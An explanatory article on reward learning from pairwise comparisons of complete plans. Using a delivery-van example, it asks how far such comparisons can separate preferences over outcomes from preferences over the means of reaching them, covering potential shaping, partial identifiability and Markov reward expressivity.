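# Can comparisons of complete plans separate what people want from how they want it done?

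## What is the difference between wanting a result and wanting a way of getting there?

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what people value from their choices. A researcher shows someone two ways of carrying out a task, asks which is better, repeats this for many pairs, and fits a scoring rule that reproduces the answers. Engineers then use the scores to train robots and language models. The options are often complete plans, which include both a result and a way of reaching it. Someone who prefers one plan may care about the result, the way of reaching it, or both, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

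A delivery van can reach a warehouse by three routes. A dispatcher compares the routes two at a time and picks the better one in each pair.

| Route | Minutes to arrival | Danger of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 40 | 1 |
| Main road | 30 | 3 |
| Cliff road | 20 | 5 |

Arrival time is an *end feature*, a property of the result, while danger is a *means feature*, a property of the drive. If the dispatcher picks the valley road over the cliff road, the dispatcher may dislike danger, which is the more obvious explanation, or may simply want the van to arrive later because nobody will unlock the warehouse gate for another forty minutes.

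### From a route to a number

The usual mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment (the van is at the junction, twelve minutes gone). An *action* is what the driver does there. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from departure to arrival, and a *segment* is a piece of one. A *reward function* gives a number to each step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let that number depend on the state where the step begins, the action, and the state where it ends. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

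G(τ) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ is a discount rate that shrinks later rewards. For a short drive, we can safely set γ to 1, so a minute lost at the end counts as much as one lost at the start.

Suppose the dispatcher's reward function subtracts 0.1 for every minute and 0.7 for every point of danger. The valley road then has a return of −4.7, the main road −5.1 and the cliff road −5.5. Nothing in this arithmetic distinguishes numbers about ends from numbers about means. The timing of the rewards doesn't distinguish them either, because the function could subtract the 4 for the valley road's forty minutes gradually or all at once at the warehouse gate, and the return would be the same. Researchers call this kind of shift potential shaping.

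Why ask for comparisons at all, instead of asking people to score each route? *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) points to experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less when making them. They still vary, though, so the fitted model has to allow for noise. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

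The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in return. The difference between the valley road and the cliff road is 0.8, so the dispatcher should pick the valley road with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. To learn a reward function, a program searches for the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) traces this use of the formula to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. It is still the usual starting point. For example, *UBP2* (2026), which is about choosing informative questions on a limited budget, applies it to segments of equal length.

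*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies the formula to whole trajectories and multiplies the difference in return by a number β, which represents how reliably the answers follow the return. Setting β to 5 raises the dispatcher's 69% to 98%. Multiplying every reward by 5 would have the same effect, so Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly leave the multiplier out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

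If we work backwards from the valley road winning 69 comparisons out of 100, we get a fitted difference in return of 0.8, which is all we can learn from comparing these two routes. The dispatcher with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 would produce this difference, but so would someone who ignores travel time and subtracts 0.2 per point of danger, or the dispatcher with the locked gate, who is indifferent to danger and *adds* 0.04 for every minute of delay.

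### Three contrasts that people run together

"Ends and means" is a slippery phrase, because it covers several contrasts that come apart on inspection.

One way to draw the distinction is by time, as Steven Byrnes (2021) does in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Someone with a preference over future states chooses by how the world will be after the course of action is finished, preferably long after. Any other kind of preference can also depend on what happens along the way. By this test, arrival time counts as part of the result and the danger of the road counts as part of the path.

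A separate distinction is whether someone values a thing for itself or for what it leads to. People often value results for themselves and paths only as instruments, but not always. A driver who avoids the cliff road because heights are frightening dislikes the path for itself, while a driver who avoids it because a crash would end the delivery has an *instrumental* preference about the same path. Early arrival is clearly a result, but people hardly ever want it for its own sake. They want it so that the parcels are on the shelf before the shop opens.

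The instrumental kind is easiest to see when people judge a segment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model such a judgement as the sum of the rewards in the segment plus a value for its final state, which stands in for whatever should come next. So a viewer might prefer a clip of the first ten minutes of the cliff road for its view of the sea, or because they believe the road leads quickly to the warehouse. Showing the complete trajectory removes much of this guesswork, but not all of it, because somebody had to decide that the trajectory was complete at the gate, even though the parcels still have to reach the shelf.

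A bad decision can also lead to a good outcome. A driver who takes the cliff road in fog may arrive after twenty minutes without a scratch, but taking that road was still a terrible decision. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. They suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the decision when they answer, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

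Knox and colleagues also describe two clips that show how much this can matter. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash against the wall with only a scrape. Adding up the rewards within each clip favors the first, because the scrape is penalized and the crash has not happened yet. Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the scrape. Their model scores a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones.

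A person can prefer good decisions without caring about means. Someone who only wants the van to arrive early can still condemn the drive through the fog, because on most foggy days it would have ended badly or late. For complete plans, the difference between judging decisions and judging results may disappear. Knox and colleagues note that scoring by regret and scoring by return give identical predictions when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. When chance is involved, as it is on any real road, the two can disagree.

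### Sen's armchair

Economists came to a version of this problem separately. Standard models of rational choice rank outcomes regardless of how they came about. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. Sen distinguishes *culmination outcomes*, which cover only what holds at the end, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which also include the process.

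The best-known illustration is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted to take it if the host insisted, but when left to choose, the same guest sits in a harder one. The guest likes the culmination outcome "guest in the comfortable chair" but declines to bring it about. This is not irrational, because the guest ranks comprehensive outcomes, and "sat in the best chair because the host insisted" is a different outcome from "grabbed the best chair".

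Sen holds that a theory of maximising behaviour can accommodate such preferences, but only if some regularities that standard models assume are changed. In a standard model, adding an option can draw a person to the new option, but it can't make a previously rejected one attractive. Yet a polite guest who leaves the only comfortable chair for somebody else will happily take either chair once a second one appears.

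Sen's notion also covers more than a trajectory as engineers usually record it. The dispatcher might order the driver onto the cliff road one day, and the driver might choose it unprompted on another. If the van passes through the same places at the same times on both days, and the driver steers the same way, the two days have the same trajectory and the same return unless the state records who chose the road. No reward function over those states and actions can express the preference of a driver who resents the first day and enjoys the second.

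Martin Sandbu's 2007 article *Valuing Processes* is about valuing the process by which an outcome arises as well as the outcome. Applied to the van, the idea is to rank pairs, each made up of an arrival and the way it came about. We can speak of "the preference over results" only if the ranking of arrivals stays the same whichever process they are paired with. If the dispatcher likes an early arrival after a calm drive but treats an early arrival after a reckless one as a reason to sack the driver, there is no separate preference over arrival times to discover.

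### Isn't everything a result, if you describe it fully enough?

Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the process as part of the outcome, which seems to remove the distinction between means and ends. "Arrived at 9:20" is a result, and "arrived at 9:20, having come by the cliff road" looks like one too. If any feature of the route can be included in the description of the result, any preference over means can be reworded as a preference over ends.

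A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that preferences over trajectories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world, and are if anything the purest form of consequentialism. *Utility versus Reward function* contains a related proof that, for an agent that knows how many steps it will take, a reward function over histories and a utility function over worlds can lead to exactly the same behaviour. This is possible because "world" here includes the agent's entire history.

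One reader of that proof raised a hard case in which a second world is better than the first, but the only way to get there is to kill everyone and replace them with happier people. A utility function that depends only on how happy the inhabitants are will rank the move as an improvement. To rank it as worse, the function has to depend on how the second world came about. The reply was that it can, since utility can depend on the whole history of states. This is a good answer, but it means that the move ranks as worse because of the path to the second world.

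Rohin Shah makes the most damaging form of the objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any rule of behaviour, however silly, one can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the rule prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule gets 1 at every step and any other agent gets less, so an agent that follows the rule maximises the function perfectly. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The construction also works for a van driver who circles a roundabout until the tank is empty. If preferences may range over entire histories, "this agent is pursuing what it prefers" is compatible with everything the agent could do.

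Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's conclusion but illustrates the starting point with a trip to Paris and back. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited an inconsistency, because the traveller wanted the trip. Byrnes makes a similar point about an imaginary restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, eventually returning to the first. If the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, this is self-defeating. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, the money buys something the customer wants. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as a mistake depends on what we allow the customer to care about.

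Direct comparisons do somewhat better than passive observation here. No assignment of returns to the three routes can fit the answers of a dispatcher who reliably prefers valley to main, main to cliff, and cliff to valley. But an objector can still avoid this conclusion in Sen's way, by counting "the cliff road, when the alternative was the valley road" as a separate item from "the cliff road, when the alternative was the main road".

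### Fixing the list

The objection is correct that no single choice can prove a person cares about means as opposed to ends, if the ends are described broadly enough. But the question still has content. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts Shah's argument as technically sound. He replies that even if everything maximises some utility function, only some things are *usefully* modelled as doing so, and knowing that something is one of them tells us about its behaviour. Similarly, the distinction between results and paths becomes useful when we restrict what may count as a result before people give their answers.

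Suppose the researcher declares in advance that arrival time is the only end feature, and write φ(τ) for the arrival time of trajectory τ. "The dispatcher cares only about results" then means that the return depends on the trajectory only through φ, so G(τ) = g(φ(τ)) for some function g. This claim could easily be false, and we can test it by adding a fourth road to the map that takes 40 minutes, like the valley road, but has a danger of 4. If the dispatcher cares only about arrival time, the two roads have equal returns and the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. With the weights of 0.1 and 0.7, the returns differ by 2.1 and the valley road should win 89% of the time. A hundred answers would easily be enough to distinguish 89% from 50%.

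The objector may respond to an 89% result by adding danger to the list of ends. That's allowed, but it is a new claim, which can be tested with two roads that are equally fast and equally dangerous but have different scenery. Each addition to the list makes the claim safer because it rules out fewer answers. Once the list contains the entire trajectory, no two different plans share all their end features, so no possible answer counts against the claim, as with Shah's twitching robot.

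Shah doesn't recommend the other extreme, counting only a snapshot of the final state. According to Shah, utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything people are interested in. Practical lists of results lie between the two extremes, and somebody has to choose them. Comparisons can show whether a person's preferences go beyond a given list, but they can't show that the list was the right one. The 89% would show only that the dispatcher cares about something besides arrival time, which need not be danger for its own sake.

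### Which side is danger on?

Danger is an awkward but useful example of a means feature because it can be read in two ways. It can mean that the cliff road is an unpleasant way to travel because it is narrow, exposed and stressful. "Danger 5" can also mean a higher chance of a terrible result, such as the van falling off the cliff.

The two can produce identical numbers. If each point of danger adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, and a crash would reduce the dispatcher's reward by 700, then the expected loss per point is 700 × 0.001 = 0.7, the same as the penalty in the example. A dispatcher who cares only about arrival time and getting the van back in one piece would choose among the three routes with the same frequencies as one who ignores crashes and hates narrow roads.

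It also matters whether people are comparing routes on a map or recordings of finished trips. A route on a map could still lead to a crash, but if a recording ends with the van safely at the gate, someone who cares only about what happened has no reason to take off points for the risk of one. A person who still marks down the cliff road may object to the drive itself, or may be judging the decision to take it, as with the driver in the fog.

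If arrival time is the only end on the list, danger counts as a means feature under both readings. If the list also includes "van and driver unharmed", the penalty of 0.7 splits into a part for fear of a crash, which belongs to the ends, and a part for dislike of the road, which stays with the means. The dispatcher's choices among the three routes don't show how large each part is.

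## How much would an unlimited supply of comparisons reveal?

Three routes make a small data set, and the obvious remedy is to ask about more. If the dispatcher had endless patience, a researcher could ask about every pair of trips that the road network allows, repeat each question a million times and record the exact share of answers favoring each trip. If something were still unknown after that, more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

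Skalse and colleagues worked out what would stay unknown even with unlimited comparisons. They describe a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data a person with that reward function would produce. For comparisons, f(R) is the complete list of choice probabilities. If the dispatcher's true reward function is R*, a learning program receives f(R*) and may settle on any R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). To see how much the data leave open, we sort all possible reward functions into groups whose members produce identical data. The program can identify the group that contains R*, but it can't determine which member is R*.

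Whether this matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Let g(R) be whatever the researcher wants to compute from the reward function R, such as the best route to the warehouse. If g(R) is the same for every member of a group, picking the wrong member does no harm. An engineer who only needs a van that drives well can accept groups that would be useless to someone asking why the dispatcher likes a route.

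### Moving a reward from the gate to the bridge

Suppose all three roads meet at a bridge, and the warehouse gate is at its far end. If we ignore minutes and danger for now, two rewards could describe what the dispatcher wants. The *arrival reward* gives 10 when the van reaches the gate and nothing before. The *bridge reward* gives 4 when the van reaches the bridge and 6 when it reaches the gate. The arrival reward seems to describe a dispatcher who cares only about the result, while the bridge reward seems to describe one who also cares about the van reaching the bridge.

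The two differ by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A *potential* Φ assigns a number to every state, and shaping changes the reward for each step by a difference in potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Set γ to 1, give the bridge a potential of 4 and give every other state a potential of 0.

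| Step | Arrival reward | Shaping term | Bridge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to bridge | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| Bridge to gate | 10 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 6 |
| Whole trip | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The totals agree for this trip, and a short proof shows that they agree for every complete trip. Add up the shaped rewards along the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

G′(τ) = G(τ) + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

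= G(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave only the potentials of the first and last states. A final state has a potential of zero by definition, and in a trajectory that never ends, the factor γⁿ shrinks the last term to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of a complete trajectory only by subtracting the potential of its starting state. In the bridge example that potential is 0.

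If we include minutes and danger again, the valley road has a return of 5.3, the main road 4.9 and the cliff road 4.5 under both rewards, so the valley road beats the cliff road 69% of the time under either one. The two rewards also give equal returns on less direct trips. When the van reverses off the bridge, the shaping term is −4, so it can't collect the 4 repeatedly by driving back and forth. If there is also a ford upstream, a van that arrives by the ford gets the full 10 at the gate.

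The example would work with any number in place of 4 and any other junction between the depot and the gate in place of the bridge. If there are a hundred such junctions, we can choose the potential at each one freely, so infinitely many reward functions fit the dispatcher's answers perfectly.

### What each kind of answer leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved results of this sort for several kinds of data. A step is *impossible* if the dynamics never produce it, like a jump from the valley straight to the gate. It is *unreachable* if no trip from a permitted starting state can contain it. Unreachable steps include all the impossible ones, as well as possible ones like a van circling a yard that no road leads to. Answers are "noisy" if they follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known β.

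| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the changes in the first row, and multiplication by a positive number |
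| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number and any change to impossible steps; in some environments, much more |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The changes in the first row, and multiplication by a positive number |

In symbols, the first row means that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same choice probabilities for every pair of complete trajectories exactly when

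R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every reachable step, where Φ has the same value k at all starting states. Half of the proof is the telescoping sum. Shaping of this kind lowers every return by k, which leaves the choice probabilities as they were.

The other half has to show that the data would expose any other change. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) ln[P / (1 − P)]

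where P is the probability of preferring A. By comparing every trip with one reference trip, the researcher learns every return up to a shared constant. Now take two reward functions whose returns differ only by a constant. When the van is on the bridge, the arrival reward still has 10 to give and the bridge reward has 6, a difference of 4. This difference has to be the same however the van continues. Otherwise two complete trips with a common beginning would differ by different amounts, and we assumed a constant. So each state has one such difference, and these differences are the potential.

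The condition on starting states matters when vans leave from more than one depot. If the harbour depot has a potential of 3 and the inland depot has a potential of 0, every trip from the harbour loses 3, so a harbour trip worth 5 drops behind an inland trip worth 4. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that whenever two distributions of trajectories have different mixes of starting states, some potential will reverse a preference between them. Comparisons rule out such potentials only when they include trips from different depots.

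Fragments reveal much more. A fragment can be a single step or empty, and an empty fragment has a return of 0. Suppose the dispatcher compares a clip of the van driving onto the bridge with an empty clip. Under the arrival reward, the dispatcher would choose each clip half the time. Under the bridge reward, the dispatcher would choose the clip of the van 98% of the time. The researcher can find the reward for any possible step this way, so these comparisons fully reveal the reward's timing.

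This would answer the question if people judged a clip by adding up the rewards in it. The example of the car and the brick wall suggests that they may well not. Researchers also tend to show clips of equal length, which rules out the empty clip.

### Why hesitation is informative

If a dispatcher's mistakes follow Bradley-Terry noise, they reveal more than perfect choices would. Mistakes are common when two routes are nearly equal and rare when they are far apart, so the rate of mistakes measures the gap between the routes, while a dispatcher who always picks the better route reveals only their order.

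Returns of 5.3, 4.9 and 4.5 fit the order valley, main, cliff, and so do returns of 100, 4.9 and −50. The difference doesn't matter as long as the van takes the road we choose. But suppose a diversion puts the van on the valley road or the cliff road with equal probability. With the original returns, the diversion is worth 4.9, the same as the main road, but with the others it is worth 25 and we should send every van that way. This is why Skalse and colleagues warn that noiseless comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy (rule for choosing actions) when chance is involved.

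How much a noiseless order leaves unknown about the rewards depends on the environment. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a person can repeatedly choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the smaller reward twice is also worth 1 + γ, so the person is indifferent between that and taking the larger reward once, and this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. In another example, a single step has a positive reward and everything after it has a reward of zero, so any positive number would produce the same order. For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give only a lower limit on how much stays unknown, and they note that more stays unknown in some environments.

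With a rich enough set of trips, though, a ranking alone can reveal the relative sizes of preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two reward functions rank *all* conceivable sequences of states and actions the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This works because the same steps recur in many combinations. Ignoring discounting, if a shortcut outranks one scenic stretch but not two, it is worth between one and two stretches, and comparing longer combinations narrows the range.

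However, "all" includes sequences that the roads don't permit. The conclusion can fail if we rank only the possible trips. Skalse and Abate's counterexample is a tree-shaped environment, in which routes branch and never rejoin. A researcher comparing a few separate roads is in a similar position.

Lotteries are a more direct way to learn sizes. We can ask the dispatcher to choose between the main road for certain and a coin toss between the valley and cliff roads. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent choices between gambles fix a person's utilities up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards, multiplying all returns means multiplying all rewards by the same number, and adding a constant to all returns means shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Lotteries therefore still can't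 distinguish the arrival reward from the bridge reward.

All of this relies on the noise having the assumed form. Suppose a dispatcher misreads the screen one time in ten, however different the routes are. Every pair then splits 90 to 10, which the formula converts into a gap of 2.2 (with β at 1). But if the valley road leads the main road by 2.2 and the main road leads the cliff road by 2.2, the valley road should lead the cliff road by 4.4, and the formula gives 2.2 again. A researcher with unlimited data would notice the contradiction, but one with a few dozen answers might miss it and report meaningless gap sizes. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that any realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be completely free of such errors.

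### What the bridge example shows about ends and means

Unlimited noisy comparisons determine how much each complete plan is worth relative to every other, but not which step gives a plan its worth. A learned reward of 4 at the bridge is therefore not evidence that the dispatcher likes bridges, because the program could have put the 4 at the gate and fit the comparisons equally well.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this freedom by treating all shaped versions of a learned reward function as equivalent and searching among them for one that is easier for people to understand. This is a sensible way to check a reward function for mistakes. But being easier to read doesn't make a version any more likely to describe where the person's satisfaction comes from.

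Still, shaping can't hide a preference between complete plans. If the dispatcher really enjoys bridges, a trip over the bridge will beat an equally quick and safe trip through the ford. No potential can cancel this preference, because a potential can't change the difference between the two trips' totals. But if every possible trip crosses the bridge, the enjoyment adds the same amount to every total, and no comparison of complete trips can detect it.

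The test with the fourth road also still works, because shaping doesn't change whether the return depends only on arrival time, which is a question about totals. Danger and delay were confused among the original three roads for a separate reason, which is that the faster roads were also more dangerous. Comparing better routes would fix that problem but not the one with the bridge.

### A van that can stop on the bridge

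Shaping alone doesn't affect how the van should be driven. A driver can't choose where the trip starts, so lowering all returns from a given start by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds under any dynamics. The telescoping sum doesn't depend on which steps are possible or how likely they are, so we can close the main road or fill the valley with fog, and the same driving will still be best under both reward functions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes the converse that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to the rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

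Noisy comparisons of complete trips also determine how a reward function ranks *all* policies, including bad ones, in the environment where the researcher collected the comparisons. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two reward functions give the same ranking when they differ only by shaping, by a positive multiple, and by moving reward among the chance outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

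The danger comes from steps that no trip in the data could contain. Suppose a van on the bridge has always had to go on to the gate or turn back. The company then lets drivers end a trip on the bridge. The dispatcher cares only about arrival, so such a trip is worth 0. The learning program has no data about stopping there and scores that step as 0, which seems like a neutral guess.

If the program happened to learn the arrival reward, it correctly scores a stopped trip 0. If it learned the bridge reward, it gives the trip 4 for reaching the bridge and 0 for stopping, a total of 4. A consistently shaped version of the arrival reward would give −4 for stopping, because the van moves from a state with a potential of 4 to a final state with a potential of 0. The bridge reward lacks this −4, so its total is 4 too high.

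An error of 4 may not change what the van does, since going on to the gate still earns another 6. But suppose a long queue at the gate costs the dispatcher 7. Going on is then worth 10 − 7 = 3 and stopping is worth 0, so the van should join the queue. Under the bridge reward, going on from the bridge earns 6 − 7 = −1 and stopping earns 0, so the van parks on the bridge with the parcels still inside.

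Both reward functions fit the original comparisons perfectly, so no amount of the original data would have revealed the difference. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states in a new environment are very different from the old ones, the learned rewards there depend mostly on how the program happens to fill in gaps. (Rewards learned from watching people act can go wrong in a new environment even when the reachable states are the same.)

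### Preferences that no reward per step can fit

So far the dispatcher has had a reward function to discover, but some reasonable preferences don't come from one. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues ask which tasks can be expressed by a *Markov* reward function, one that depends only on the current step. One kind of task they consider is a ranking of trajectories, which can cover how a goal is reached as well as whether it is reached. They prove that some of these rankings fit no Markov reward function.

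Their counterexample needs only four trajectories. In the van example, a trip has two legs, and on each leg the driver takes either the coast road or the motorway. The dispatcher likes variety and ranks both mixed trips above both uniform ones. Let c₁ and m₁ be the rewards for the coast road and the motorway on the first leg, and c₂ and m₂ the rewards on the second. The mixed trips return c₁ + m₂ and m₁ + c₂, and the uniform trips return c₁ + c₂ and m₁ + m₂. The two mixed returns have the same total as the two uniform returns, even if the second leg is discounted, so the mixed trips can't both score higher than both uniform trips.

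More data doesn't help either. Say the dispatcher picks the mixed trip 90% of the time, and the researcher asks about each pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when all four trips have the same return, so it predicts 50% for every pair. A researcher who looked only at the fitted rewards would conclude that the dispatcher doesn't care which roads the van takes.

One solution is to record more in the state. If the state on the second leg includes the road taken on the first, the motorway can have one reward after the coast road and another after the motorway. Abel and colleagues mostly take the states as given. They provide an efficient procedure for a given environment and ranking, which writes the ranking as linear inequalities between returns and either finds a Markov reward function that fits or determines that none exists. They also show that a task can have a fitting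 reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

These cases aren't rare, at least for a related kind of task in which someone specifies a set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues drew 200 such sets at random for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no fitting reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

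Skalse and Abate describe three other families of preference that cause trouble, and all of them could easily come up in judgements about means:

- **Several objectives.** A dispatcher might rank policies by safety and use speed only to break ties, or ask for the fastest driving that keeps danger below a limit. A single reward function can reproduce a ranking built from several objectives only if some weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, neither of these rules qualifies.
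- **Aversion to risk.** Someone may prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by bending the utility scale so that extra reward counts for less and less. Skalse and Abate's theorem about noiseless rankings implies that no second Markov reward function can have the bent scale as its return over all sequences.
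- **What could have happened.** An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" is about the options open to the driver, who need not ever use them. A van could pass through the same places on two days, with room to turn round on only one of them. An ordinary reward function can match the instruction in any one environment, but someone has to work out in advance which states allow a return, and no single function matches it in every environment.

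The last family resembles Sen's examples, in which the value of a choice depends on the other options available. In each case the fitted model will still produce rewards, and only comparing its predictions with the actual answers will show that something is missing.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When many reward functions fit the data, most learning programs return one of them and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is arbitrary and comes with no estimate of how wrong it might be. They begin with the *feasible set* F, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. They also define a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad an answer x would be if r were the true reward function. Their rule is to pick the answer whose worst possible loss is smallest:

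minimise over x: max L(r, x) for r in F

In their example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The program has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. It receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The reward functions that fit this feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

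Halving the worst error is useful, and knowing its size is arguably more useful. Lazzati and Metelli analyse one algorithm in detail, which estimates preferences between two policies. They leave robust algorithms for many other uses to future work.

The approach gives very different results for different questions about the van. If we ask how much better the valley road is than the cliff road, every fitting reward function gives 0.8, so the worst error is zero. Suppose instead we ask how much of the 10 arises at the bridge, and assume that neither the bridge nor the gate has a negative reward. The answer could then be anything from 0 to 10, so the robust answer is 5, with a worst error of 5.

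The robust rule also fails on the day of the long queue. Let b be the reward at the bridge, and suppose the program still scores the unseen stop as 0. Stopping on the bridge is then worth b, and going on is worth 3. Going on could be worse than stopping by as much as 7, if b is 10, while stopping could be worse than going on by at most 3, if b is 0. The robust rule therefore leaves the van on the bridge, and the dispatcher, for whom b is actually 0, loses the full 3. To prevent this, the researcher would have to include trips that end on the bridge among the comparisons.

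## Which plans have to be compared?

We can't learn what a driver wants by asking them to compare the valley, main and cliff roads, however often we ask, because each step from one road to the next saves ten minutes and adds two points of danger. We need to ask about other roads, but only some will help.

The simplest model gives each plan a score:

score = −a × minutes − b × danger

Here a is the penalty per minute and b is the penalty per point of danger. One weights an end feature and the other weights a means feature, so comparisons that determine both a and b separate ends from means, at least within this short list of features.

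Suppose two drivers choose their own roads. Driver P has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, and driver Q has a = 0.06 and b = 0.2. The cliff road beats the main road by 10a − 2b, which is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for P and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for Q. Both therefore choose the cliff road 55% of the time. They agree just as closely on the other two pairs, so we could watch them for years without noticing that P minds danger twice as much as Q does.

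### Opening a tunnel

Now a tunnel opens that takes 30 minutes and has a danger of 1. It is as quick as the main road and two points safer, so its advantage is 2b. P picks the tunnel over the main road 69% of the time and Q picks it 60% of the time. For P, 69% means 2b = 0.8, so b = 0.4. Putting that into 10a − 2b = 0.2 gives a = 0.1.

Repeating a comparison between two plans often enough reveals one number, the weighted sum of the differences between their features. The original roads differ by (−10 minutes, +2 danger) or by twice that, which is a single direction. The tunnel and the main road differ by (0, −2), which is a new direction. In general, to find the weights of n features we need n differences, none of which is a sum of multiples of the others. In linear algebra terms, the differences have to span the feature space.

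If they don't, we can change the weights in some way without affecting any choice. On the original roads, we can do this by raising a by 0.01 and b by 0.05, and four such steps turn Q into P. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the trips in one environment span fewer directions than the trips in two environments together, some wrong set of weights agrees with all the feedback anyone could collect in the first environment but ranks a pair of trips wrongly in the second. A town without a tunnel is an example of the first environment.

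Spanning is necessary, but if the plans are too similar, telling the drivers apart can still take a very large number of answers. Suppose we replace the tunnel with a lane that takes 30 minutes and has a danger of 2.9. Comparing the lane with the main road also isolates danger, but P would pick the lane 51.0% of the time and Q 50.5%. We would need about 80,000 answers from each driver for the gap between these rates to reach two standard errors, compared with about 220 with the tunnel.

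### The price of danger in minutes

These calculations assume that we know β, the multiplier for how reliably answers follow the scores. If we don't, we can learn only the products βa and βb from the choices. β cancels when we divide one product by the other, so we can still find the ratio of a to b. That ratio tells us that P will accept a delay of 4 minutes to avoid a point of danger, and Q will accept 3⅓ minutes.

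Suppose Q answers less reliably than P, with a β of 0.5 instead of 1. Q's weights are then 0.12 and 0.4, so both drivers give danger the same weight and Q is more impatient. For a single driver, usually only the ratio of the weights matters. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) teach robots from comparisons and judge a learned set of weights only by its direction.

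### A learner that can't see danger

If nobody tells the program about danger, it can explain the choices only by minutes. On the three original roads, P's choices then fit a weight of 0.02 per minute, a fifth of the true value, because the program has subtracted the danger from the value of the time saved. In general, it learns a − 0.2b. For the dispatcher, whose weights are 0.1 and 0.7, this is −0.04, so the program mistakes the dispatcher for the one with the locked gate, who wants the van to be late.

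The wrong model predicts every choice among those three roads perfectly, so its fit doesn't reveal the mistake. Comparing the tunnel with the equally quick main road would show that the model is wrong, but not which feature is missing.

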